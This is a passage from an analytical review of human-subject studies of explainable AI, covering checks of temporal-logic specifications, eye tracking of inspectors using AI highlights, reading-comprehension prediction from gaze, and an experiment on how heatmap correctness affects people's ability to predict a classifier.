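Accuracy tended to be slightly lower for longer and more deeply nested specifications, but the effect was not significant. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so the range may have been too narrow to show an effect. Some researchers nevertheless use length as a stand-in for readability. *Guided by Stars* (2025), which proposes using temporal logic to explain time series classification, reports the number of parts and variables in its formulas as "readability statistics". Such counts may be useful for comparing formulas, but they do not measure whether people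 can read the formulas.

### Confidence, familiarity and preferred format

Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (d = 0.09). A randomly chosen participant's average confidence on right answers would be higher than another's on wrong answers only about 53% of the time. A difference this small can be significant because the researchers compared each person's confidence on right and wrong answers, which removes the much larger differences in how confident people generally are. A supervisor could not have used these ratings to decide which answers to check again.

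The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A test on so few people could easily have missed a modest difference, but the other 49 participants showed only a very small one (d = 0.12). Participants familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28) and their scores varied widely. Their extra confidence was therefore partly justified on average, but it did not indicate which of their answers were wrong.

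Participants rated their own familiarity, and some rated it too high because they counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic or thought that speaking several languages made them familiar with linguistics. The researchers read participants' written descriptions of their experience and lowered the ratings that the descriptions did not support. Familiarity predicted accuracy both before and after this correction.

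After the test, participants tended to prefer the text format. Several wrote that it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out. Opinions were most divided on the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. An evaluator who relied on preferences would have recommended the text and might have expected it to improve checking.

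The preference may have been reasonable, because text may be less tiring or quicker to read. The paper does not compare response times between formats. But people who read the rules in English still had to work out what they allowed, so unfamiliar symbols cannot explain all of the errors.

### Reading a rule and checking its consequences

People do better when they only have to read a formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a related language with similar operators. They gave questions to two classes of students and to 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When translating formulas into English, the two classes made errors in 23% and 24% of their answers, and the researchers in 15%. When translating English sentences into formulas, both classes made errors in 47% of their answers, and the researchers in 28%.

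Many errors came from reading extra meaning into a formula. One formula meant "if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps from now". Some people read it as a rule that applied whenever the light was on, which would make the light keep coming back. Many students also thought that "x until y" allowed x to go on forever, when it guarantees that y will eventually happen.

Greenman and colleagues also found signs of misunderstanding in correct answers. An automatic marker would give full credit for "x until y, and y eventually happens", because the second part is redundant. But adding it suggests that the writer does not know that "until" already guarantees y.

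Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a particular sequence of events obeyed a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, where people had to consider every possible plan. But people again had more trouble when the correct answer was no, so the tendency to approve is probably not specific to the capture-the-flag game.

Training reduces such errors without removing them. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people who knew Z, a notation for specifying software. In one of their four experiments, participants were right 98% of the time when told "if A then B" and that A was true, from which B follows. They were right only 73% of the time when told "if A then B" and that A was false, from which nothing follows about B. Accuracy correlated about as well with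 self-rated expertise (0.45) as with years of experience (0.41). People's ratings of their general expertise can therefore be informative even if their confidence in particular answers is not, as in the capture-the-flag experiment.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result. People with no training in logic used an interface called ASQ-IT to describe behaviour of an AI agent that interested them, and the interface turned their descriptions into temporal logic queries. They mostly chose relevant queries and understood the output, though some struggled with the more complicated options. They found the system easier with practice. Temporal logic can evidently help novices ask about an agent's behaviour, but describing one kind of behaviour is easier than deciding whether a set of rules excludes every failure.

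### Making people construct examples

If people approve a specification after imagining one winning plan, making them work through more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a simpler game. A robot had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one square of a red player, and each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

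A control group only gave answers. Two other groups had to draw plans on the grid before answering. They could answer "valid" only after drawing three plans that obeyed the specification and won, and "invalid" only after drawing one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any plan that broke the rules, while the other received no such feedback.

| Group | People who completed the task seriously | Accuracy | Average time |
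|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing plans without feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing plans with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out four people who thought aloud and eight who met the researchers' criteria for having given up. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15%. All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing plans took up to twice as long for no clear benefit. However, the groups were small, so the study would have missed a real gain of ten points about half the time.

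The drawings help explain why the exercise had so little effect. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification. Right answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with plans that obeyed the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. Someone who draws three winning plans that obey the rules has understood the rules, but three wins don't prove that every plan wins, and the exercise may have encouraged people to think they do. Others were marked correct for answering "invalid", but their reason was wrong because the losing plan they had drawn broke the rules.

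One participant described a better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. If even that robot could not get caught while obeying the rules, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time.

Confidence was again a poor guide to correctness. It did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group, though the difference was moderate among people who drew plans without feedback. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32).

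Participants' comments would also have given a misleading picture of the three designs. Fourteen people said they found the task confusing or frustrating. Eight had drawn plans without feedback, five had only given answers, and one had drawn plans with feedback. The software's feedback apparently made the work more bearable, but accuracy was almost the same with and without it.

### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

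The second experiment looks like an improvement of 20 points, but much of the difference could come from the number of answers. A standard correction for guessing assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options:

share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

This gives (0.45 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 18%, for the first experiment and (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 30%, for the second. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. These figures are still rough, because participants in the first experiment did not guess evenly but favoured "valid".

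The experiments also differed in their games, training and participants. Hurley and colleagues used longer specifications, of 43 to 97 symbols, which should have made their task harder. They excluded people who gave up, which probably raised the average. They found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the strong tendency to approve in the first experiment did not clearly recur.

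### Objections to the experiments

Participants had only a short introduction to the notation and had never done this kind of checking. Someone who worked with one robot for months would learn which mistakes its specifications tend to contain. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that exercises like theirs usually show strong benefits over a semester or longer, and that a single session may be too short.

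The experts were also new to the task, because people in formal methods write specifications, or study programs that learn them, but seldom validate them by hand. Siu and colleagues suggest that auditors or quality inspectors, who look for ways rules can fail, might do better. Their sample of experts was small, and Hurley and colleagues had only seven people who rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. Neither experiment can show how well an experienced specialist would do with suitable training.

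A more fundamental objection is that nobody needs to do this work by hand. Once the rules and winning conditions are in formal logic, a program can search for a plan that obeys the rules and loses. Hurley and colleagues reply that the game stands in for goals that are hard to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". They needed a precise goal so that they could score answers against a ground truth. This is reasonable, but it means the game is a proxy task. People might be better at judging danger to a cyclist than the consequences of an abstract game, or they might be worse because real traffic is more complicated.

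The objections limit what the experiments show about specialists and practical work. They do little to defend the broad claim that formal specifications are inherently interpretable, because that claim does not assume months of training or help from software. Siu also told MIT News that the specifications were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those of any real system. A narrower claim, that trained people can usually say what a short formula means, fits the results of Greenman and colleagues well.

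### How often researchers test the claim

The two experiments come from overlapping teams at one laboratory, and few others have tested whether people can validate such specifications. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 they found, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their approach. None had asked anyone other than the authors to interpret a specification.

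Explainable AI as a whole has only a slightly better record of testing its methods on people. Suh and colleagues, including Siu and Hurley, found such tests in 0.7% of papers. In an account by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Suh recalls expecting 30% or 40%.

Suh and colleagues searched for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so they missed papers whose abstracts mentioned only a "user study". The 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues analysed would alone amount to 3.3% of the 18,254 papers in the count. Smaller surveys that examined each paper directly vary widely. Suh and colleagues cite one that found no tests with people in 23 workshop papers, and another that found them in 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning. Even if the true number of papers with human tests were ten times what they found, it would be only 7% of the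 total.

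## Eye movements of inspectors working with AI highlights

Siu and colleagues suspected that people approved faulty specifications because they stopped searching once they had found one winning plan. The answers could not confirm this, because a person who stops too early and a person who misjudges a losing plan both answer "valid". When people search an image instead of a set of rules, researchers can tell these two mistakes apart with an eye tracker.

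### What an eye tracker records

Laboratory eye trackers record where a person is looking up to 1,000 times a second. Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, describe eye movements in reading as a series of fixations and saccades. In a fixation, the gaze rests on one spot, typically for 200 to 250 milliseconds. In a saccade, it jumps to the next spot in about 30 milliseconds.

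Researchers usually mark areas of interest on the screen, such as a warning label, and add up how long the fixations in each area last to get its dwell time. Three fixations of 220, 250 and 180 milliseconds on the label give a dwell time of 650 milliseconds. Many eye trackers also measure the diameter of the pupil, which tends to widen with mental effort.

Researchers who treat these records as evidence of thought have to assume that the eye rests on whatever the mind is processing, for as long as the processing takes. The psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed this for reading in 1980. The assumption holds well enough to be useful, but people can daydream while looking at a page, and they can notice things at the edge of their vision.

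### Looking for faulty chocolate

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments in which people inspected photographs of chocolate moulds with an AI system's help. Each experiment had 30 participants, who came from a university's volunteer pool rather than a factory. Each mould held 81 bars and at most one fault. The figures below come from the second experiment, in which every fault was a small fracture that was hard to see.

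Before each mould appeared, participants saw a message with the AI system's verdict on the chocolate, either "faulty" or "okay". They then had five seconds to give their own answer. In one half of the experiment, a red box also marked the suspected fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

The researchers simulated the system and made it fully correct in 70% of trials. In another 10%, it correctly reported a fault but put the box around an intact bar. Real systems can make this mistake because the explanation often comes from a separate program, which can point to the wrong place even when the classifier is right.

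| What the system did | Wrong answers: verdict only | Wrong answers: with boxes | Looked at the fault: verdict only | Looked at the fault: with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault, box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9%* | 73.5% | 93.9%* |
| Reported a fault, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1%* | 74.9% | 53.6%* |
| Missed a fault | 43.1% | 50.9% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 9.5% | 6.7% | – | – |
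| Passed an intact mould | 2.8% | 2.2% | – | – |

*Significantly different from the verdict alone.

When participants received only the verdict, the first two rows describe identical screens, so the small differences between them are chance.

Across all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. As with the nutrition aid, these averages include cases in which the explanation did harm. Correct boxes prevented about 31 errors per 100 faults, while misplaced boxes caused about 25 per 100. At those rates, the boxes would reduce errors on the faults that the system reported as long as no more than about 55% of the boxes were misplaced. The rates would probably change, though, because people who saw that many misplaced boxes would learn to ignore the boxes.

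When participants made errors with misplaced boxes, they had apparently checked the box, found intact chocolate and concluded that the system was wrong about the whole mould. Overreliance on the verdict does not explain these errors, because the verdict was correct in those trials. A correct verdict with a misplaced box led to about as many errors as a wrong verdict with no box.

### Telling an overlooked fault from a misjudged one

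An error rate of 54.1% does not show whether participants never looked at the fault or looked at it and decided it was nothing. The remedy depends on which happened. A factory could get inspectors to search more by showing the box only after they have looked over the mould themselves, but inspectors who misjudge what they see need sharper images or better training.

The eye movements suggest that most of the extra errors came from participants not looking at the fault. With misplaced boxes, they looked at it in 53.6% of trials, compared with 74.9% when they had only the verdict. This 21-point drop is close to the 25-point rise in errors. Participants also spent less time searching the rest of the mould, 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6.

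Not looking at the fault cannot explain every error. With misplaced boxes, participants failed to look at the fault in 46.4% of trials but gave the wrong answer in 54.1%. Even if they answered wrongly every time they did not look at it, they must have looked at the fault and still answered "okay" in at least 7.7% of trials. When the system gave only a verdict, the same subtraction gives at least 4%. These are minimums, because participants sometimes gave the right answer without looking at the fault. They must have done so in at least 4% of trials with correct boxes, either because they trusted the system or because they saw the fault in their peripheral vision.

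Response times would not have shown that participants searched the mould for less time when the boxes were misplaced. They took 2.9 seconds with misplaced boxes and 3.1 seconds with the verdict alone, which is not a significant difference. With misplaced boxes, they searched the rest of the mould for a second less but spent much of that time inspecting the empty box.

Inspectors also cut their search short when the system reported a fault in an intact mould, searching the rest of the mould for 2.1 seconds instead of 3.9. Their error rate did not rise, because there was no fault to miss. Shorter searches led to more errors only when there was a fault elsewhere in the mould.

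Eye movements cannot show why participants stopped searching. Müller and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong highlight, which would be a gap in their understanding of the system. Or they may have known this and decided that searching 80 other bars was not worth the effort. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by asking participants what they thought an empty box meant, but they report no such question and no ratings of understanding.

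The first experiment showed the same pattern with smaller effects. It used six kinds of fault, some easy to spot. Misplaced boxes raised the error rate from 17.2% to 27.4%. In both experiments, individuals varied widely, from a few who barely searched to a few who searched at length. Two thirds of the moulds contained a fault, far more than in most factories, so inspectors who rarely find faults might search differently.

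### What a longer look can mean

In the chocolate experiments, the researchers knew where the fault was, so they could interpret a look at that spot. Eye movements are harder to interpret without a known target. A reader may dwell on a sentence because it is interesting, difficult or confusing. Pupil size is ambiguous too, because pupils also respond to light and excitement.

In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) collected eye movements and ratings from people reading news articles that an AI system had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a label. One group then read eight with a one-line label saying that AI had been used, and the other read eight with a detailed statement of what the AI tool had done and how people had checked it. After each article, participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration,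 which gave a workload score of up to 30.

| Average per article | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 2.47 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Total fixation time (seconds) | 53.5 | 58.7* | 49.5 |
| Number of saccades | 208 | 222* | 187 |

*Significantly higher than with the detailed label.

Prajod and colleagues conclude that one-line labels made people read with more scrutiny, and that the ratings did not capture this. They argue that readers learn from a short label that AI played a part but not which part, so they look for signs of it in the article. In interviews, several participants called the one-line labels ambiguous. The researchers therefore relied on self-report to interpret the eye movements.

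The averages could also reflect a difference in reading speed between the groups. Different people saw the two kinds of label, and the no-label figures combine both groups. The one-line group's fixation time was about 5 seconds above the no-label average, and the detailed group's was about 4 seconds below it. The same pattern would appear if the one-line group simply read more slowly and the labels had no effect. Only 30 people had usable eye-tracking data, so chance could have produced such a difference. Comparing each group's reading of labelled articles with its own reading of unlabelled ones would help to show whether the labels had an effect.

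Ratings and eye movements showed the same difference between article topics. Without labels, participants rated political articles as more demanding than lifestyle articles (10.4 against 8.0) and spent longer on them (59.6 seconds against 47.3). Pupil size did not differ noticeably between the two. The researchers suspect that curiosity about unfamiliar lifestyle topics widened people's pupils, hiding the effect of difficulty.

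Nobody took a comprehension test. If the one-line labels caused the extra time, readers could have spent it understanding the article better or worrying about who wrote it.

### Predicting comprehension from eye movements

If eye movements closely reflected comprehension, a computer could use them to tell whether readers had understood a text. Yevgeni Berzak's group at the Technion in Israel has tested this on a large scale. In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 360 native English speakers who read newspaper paragraphs and answered a multiple-choice question after each one, without being able to look back. The researchers trained models to predict from a person's eye movements over a paragraph whether they would answer correctly.

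Half of the participants did not see the question before reading, and they answered 81% of the questions correctly. To avoid rewarding a program that simply predicted a right answer every time, the researchers used

balanced accuracy = (share of right answers identified + share of wrong answers identified) / 2.

Such a program identifies all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so it scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

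The best model scored 59.2%. A model given only the text and the question scored 58.7%, because some questions are harder than others for everyone. Eye movements therefore added half a percentage point. Models that used eye movements without the text scored between 51% and 52%. For participants who saw the question before reading, the best model scored 58.0% and the text-only model 57.1%.

The group later worked with researchers in Zurich and Potsdam on *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a shared set of tests for such models. The tests use a different score, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing again gives 50%. In the published results for three collections of readers, the best models with eye movements scored 62.9%, 57.4% and 59.0%, compared with 61.1%, 55.9% and 56.3% for the text-only model. Even these gains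 of two or three points may be slightly too large, because picking the best of a dozen models by their test scores favours lucky ones.

Eye movements help more when the text-only model has no earlier answers about a text to learn from. For new texts in EyeBench's *PoTeC RC* results, the text-only model scored 48.2%, no better than guessing, while a simple model based on average eye-movement measures scored 55.9%. In EyeBench's *SBSAT RC* results, the corresponding scores were 43.7% and 52.3%. A newer model small enough to run on a personal device did no better, scoring 52.9% for new texts and 55.4% for new readers (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026, *LEXIC*).

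Shubi and colleagues leave open whether the models are inadequate, the recordings contain too few wrong answers, or eye movements carry too little information about comprehension. The models also have to predict whether answers are correct, which is an unreliable measure of comprehension. A person can understand most of a paragraph but miss the one detail needed for the answer, or understand nothing and guess correctly from four options.

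Predictions from eye movements improve when researchers combine many passages and estimate a person's general ability. In *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading*, Frenkel, Falah and colleagues (2026) scored more than 1,200 people reading in English as a second language by how closely their eye movements resembled those of native readers. In the larger of two collections, the best version of this score had a correlation of 0.54 with a vocabulary test, compared with 0.48 for reading speed alone, which can be measured with a clock. Two conventional English tests in the same collection had a correlation of 0.55 with each other, so the eye-movement score did fairly well.

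The eye-movement score was also very reliable. When the researchers split the passages into two random halves, the scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93. But reading speed was just as reliable. The eye-movement score was biased, too. Among people with the same vocabulary score, those whose native language resembled English tended to score higher. Frenkel and colleagues removed most of this bias with a statistical correction.

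People's eye movements are better evidence of what they are trying to do than of whether they succeed. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) reports relatively high accuracy in distinguishing people looking for specific information from people reading normally.

### Eye tracking as a test of translations

Researchers have also used readers' eye movements to judge texts. The idea is old in machine translation. *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires* (2018) cites earlier papers such as "Eye tracking as an automatic MT evaluation technique". Evaluators normally ask people to score a translation, but *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026) notes that they can instead record people's eye movements as they read it. If readers keep stopping and going back, the translation is probably clumsy.

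This works best for faults that disrupt reading. Suppose a medicine's instructions say "do not take with food" and the translation says "take with food". The translated sentence is short and fluent, so readers will read it quickly and come away with the opposite meaning. Only a comparison with the original, or a question about when to take the medicine, would expose the error. Modern translation systems produce fluent text, so smooth reading is weaker evidence of a good translation than it was when their output was often ungrammatical.

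### Human gaze as a standard for heatmaps

Some researchers use eye movements to evaluate explanations without showing them to the people whose eyes they track. In *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2021) propose SIDU, a method that explains AI picture classifiers with heatmaps. To evaluate it, they showed five people 100 pictures for three seconds each and asked what kind of object was in each one. They turned the fixations on each picture into a heatmap of human attention, treated it as the ground truth, and measured how well the AI heatmaps matched it. SIDU's heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.33 with the human ones, compared with 0.27 for the Grad-CAM method and 0.20 for RISE.

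This standard is flawed because a heatmap is supposed to show what the *system* used. Suppose a system recognises dogs by the grass behind them. An accurate heatmap would highlight the grass and score badly, because people look at the dog. A program that ignored the system and always highlighted the main object would score well but hide a flaw that users need to know about.

The paper's results show that the two standards can rank the methods differently. Muddamsetty and colleagues also tested the heatmaps without people, by removing or adding the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the system's confidence in its classification changed. SIDU did best on these tests for everyday pictures. RISE beat Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM matched human gaze better than RISE on two of the three measures of overlap. On medical images, for which the researchers did not record eye movements, Grad-CAM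 beat SIDU.

A heatmap that closely matches human gaze may look sensible to people, which could raise their ratings of it. The match is not evidence that they understand the system. The five participants never saw a heatmap or the system's classifications, and nobody asked them to predict what the system would do.

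## Predicting a classifier whose true rule is known

The standards for judging SIDU's heatmaps could conflict because nobody knew exactly what the classifier had used in each picture. Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating a classifier whose rule they had chosen. They could then make heatmaps that were wrong by a known amount and test how much the errors affected people's ability to predict the classifier.

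### Peaks and valleys

The classifier sorted time series, which are values recorded one after another and drawn as a curve, like a patient's temperature chart. The researchers started each curve with a random walk of 200 points, in which every point differs from the one before by a small random step. They then added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 points wide, at a random place.

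A random walk has its own bumps and dips, and the researchers made these about as large as the added feature. People therefore needed the heatmap to know which bump or dip was the added feature. Even a perfect heatmap showed only where the feature was, so to predict the class, people also had to look at the curve there and learn that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

The researchers made heatmaps less correct by moving the highlighting sideways. At 85% correctness, 85% of the highlighted stretch covered the feature and the rest covered a neighbouring part of the curve that did not affect the class. The other levels were 100%, 70% and 55%. The heatmaps had the same colours, noise and smoothing at every level, so people could not tell how correct a heatmap was from its appearance.

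People could not use prior knowledge, because the curves stood for nothing and their axes had no labels. This is an advantage over experiments with pictures. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which people often classified images correctly despite poor heatmaps, probably because they recognised the objects themselves. Ignoring the explanations also worked well in the prediction task with the nutrition aid, but people who ignored the heatmaps in the experiment with curves could expect to score little more than the 50% they would get by guessing.

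The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took part online, and each saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They first predicted the class of 20 training curves and learned the AI's decision after each one. They then did the same for 20 test curves, without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

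### How well people predicted

| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy on the test | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points |

People predicted significantly worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, by about 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations respectively. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

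Accuracy hardly changed between the 70% and 55% levels, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more (two extra errors in 20 questions). They interpret this as a sign of a threshold below which further errors in the heatmap no longer matter. However, accuracy at the 70% level was already within 4.4 points of guessing, so it could not have fallen by 10 points without dropping below chance. A steady decline of about 7 points per step that stops at chance would fit the four averages about as well.

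The group shown fully correct heatmaps averaged 69%, but few people in it scored near that, because their scores formed two clusters. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right, while many others scored close to chance. If those 23 averaged 90%, the other 28 averaged about 52%. Luck can't explain the high scores, since a person who guesses has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right.

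Fewer people reached high scores when the heatmaps were less correct, and nobody got more than 15 right when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct. Incorrect heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the classifier at all. An evaluator who looked only at the averages might have concluded instead that they made everyone slightly worse.

Participants who learned to predict the classifier seem to have done so quickly. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, average accuracy was reliably above chance by the seventh training curve. Baer and colleagues do not know why so many others never learned to predict, even with a perfect heatmap. Some may not have tried very hard. Half of all participants finished within about 12 minutes, although the researchers had expected them to take 20.

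### What people said they understood

With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people said they understood, compared with 40% and 37% at the two lowest levels of correctness. An evaluator with only the ratings or only the test scores would therefore have preferred the fully correct heatmaps to the worst ones.

The ratings were a much less accurate measure of how many people could predict the classifier. More than a third of the people at the two lowest levels said they understood, although none of them predicted well. They had received feedback on 20 training curves, on which their groups did about as well as guessing. Some may have meant only that they understood what the highlighting stood for.

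Overall, the correlations between people's ratings and their prediction accuracy were at most 0.24. Among people with fully correct heatmaps, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, but Baer and colleagues found no such relationship among people with less correct heatmaps. They suggest that the mismatch between ratings and tests in earlier research may depend partly on the explanations people received.

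This would be a problem for evaluators, because ratings would be informative only when the explanations were correct, and with a real system the evaluator usually doesn't know whether they are. But the result could have a less interesting cause. If nearly everyone at the lower levels was guessing, their scores differed mostly by luck, and no rating could correlate well with them.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

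Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, give the standard formula for how much unreliable measures weaken a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

The true *r* is the correlation that perfectly reliable measures would show. Suppose people's understanding and their opinion of it have a true correlation of 0.60. If the rating has a reliability of 0.80 and the quiz 0.50, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of 0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 0.38.

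Dang and colleagues use this to help explain a common result in psychology. Self-report and behavioural measures of self-control, empathy, creativity and several other traits have average correlations of only 0 to 0.20. Many behavioural measures are unreliable, but correcting for unreliability does not always raise the correlation, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The following calculation applies the formula to the heatmap experiment, using only Baer and colleagues' published averages and standard deviations. They did not make this calculation themselves. It assumes that each person's answers are independent of one another and that all 20 test questions are equally hard.

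If everyone had the same chance *m* of answering correctly, luck alone would give their scores a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of *m*(1 − *m*)/20. For people who guess, this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125, which is a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The standard deviation at 55% correctness was 12.5 points, only slightly more than guessing would produce.

The second step is to compare this variance with the observed one. With *k* questions, an average score of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*,

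reliability = k/(k − 1) × [1 − m(1 − m)/(k × s²)].

The factor k/(k − 1) is a small correction for the fact that *m*(1 − *m*)/*k* slightly overstates the variance due to luck when people differ in ability. For fully correct heatmaps, the variance expected from luck is 0.690 × 0.310 / 20 = 0.0107, and the observed variance is 0.237² = 0.0562. The reliability is therefore 20/19 × (1 − 0.0107/0.0562) = 0.85. At 55% correctness, it is 20/19 × (1 − 0.0125/0.0156) = 0.21.

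The third step is to calculate the correlations to expect at the lower levels if the ratings were as good there as at 100%. This means multiplying the observed correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 by √(reliability at that level / 0.85). The reliability of the ratings is unknown, but it cancels out if it is the same in every group.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Variance expected from luck | Observed variance | Reliability of accuracy scores | Correlations to expect |
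|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0107 | 0.0562 | 0.85 | 0.28 to 0.43 (observed) |
| 85% | 0.0117 | 0.0320 | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.0124 | 0.0172 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| 55% | 0.0125 | 0.0156 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.21 |

In a group of 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. The expected correlations at 70% and 55% are all lower than that, so the study would probably have found no significant relationship at either level even if people judged their own understanding as well as people with fully correct heatmaps did. The low correlations there are therefore very weak evidence against the ratings.

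Noise explains the result at 85% less well, because the scores there were fairly reliable and the expected correlations are almost as high as those at 100%. Chance could still explain it, since a group of 51 people would fail to show a significant correlation about 60% of the time if the expected correlation were 0.25, and about 20% of the time if it were 0.38. Even a correlation of exactly zero at 85% would have differed significantly from the one at 100% only for ratings whose correlation at 100% was at least about 0.38.

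People at 85% also differed less in their real ability to predict. After removing variation due to luck, the standard deviation was about 15 points, compared with 22 at 100%. Correlations tend to be weaker when people differ less. If an extra point of real ability raised ratings by the same amount in both groups, we would expect correlations of only about 0.17 to 0.27 at 85%.

These figures are rough. If some test curves were harder than others, the true reliabilities are somewhat higher than the estimates. The standard deviations are also uncertain in groups of about 50, so the reliability at the two lowest levels could be anywhere from zero to a little over 0.5. People may have judged themselves better at some levels than at others, but the calculation shows that the experiment had little chance of detecting such a difference.

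Allowing for the test's unreliability also does little to improve the case for the ratings at 100%, where the test was reliable. Even a perfect measure of people's ability to predict would have had correlations of only about 0.30 to 0.47 with these ratings, and so shared 9% to 22% of their variation. The rest could come from unreliable ratings or from people misjudging themselves.

The four groups can still be compared despite the noise in individual scores, because luck largely averages out across 50 people. A test can be good at comparing groups but poor at ranking the people within them. *Reliability and statistical power* (2026) gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. Blue ink is harder to name when the word is "red" than when it is "blue". Researchers can demonstrate this effect with a small sample, but a person who shows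 a large effect in one session may show a small one in the next.

Hedge and colleagues called this the "reliability paradox" in a 2018 paper that retested people on seven common tasks. People are hard to rank on the Stroop task because nearly everyone shows the effect. At 70% correctness, participants were hard to rank for the opposite reason, since hardly anyone had learned to predict the classifier.

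### Predicting well and describing the wrong rule

As well as making predictions, participants in the experiment described the AI's rule in their own words. Two coders compared these descriptions with the true rule. They marked an answer correct if it named the peaks or valleys in a particular part of the curve, and incorrect if it named something else, such as the overall trend or the position of the highlighting. A third category was for people who reported no pattern or described only the heatmap, such as by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

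The coders agreed on 173 of the 200 answers before discussing the rest. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.745. The descriptions were therefore harder to score than the predictions, but clear enough to score fairly consistently.

Of the 23 people who got at least 16 predictions right with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 described the rule correctly. Nine named a wrong pattern and two named none. By the prediction test, 45% of the group understood the classifier. If the evaluator also required a correct description, the figure would be 24%.

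Psychologists have long known that people can do a task without being able to explain how. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared people's performance with their answers to a written questionnaire given afterwards, much as Baer and colleagues did. Dienes and Berry (1997) summarise research showing that people can learn to keep a complex system at a target level without being able to describe how to make the decisions, and to classify strings of letters that follow hidden rules without being able to state those rules fully.

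Some of the evidence for this has a simpler explanation. In a few experiments, people who controlled a system well did worse on the questionnaire than people who controlled it badly. Later experiments suggested that good controllers keep the system near its target, so they see less of its other behaviour and are less able to answer questions about it. That explanation would not apply to the heatmap experiment, because people's predictions did not affect which curves they saw.

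The nine people may also have known more than they wrote. Someone might write "upward trend" and mean the rise towards a peak in the highlighted stretch. The coders would probably mark this wrong, since they counted trends as incorrect. Baer and colleagues therefore advise caution and suggest follow-up interviews, or having people think aloud as they predict.

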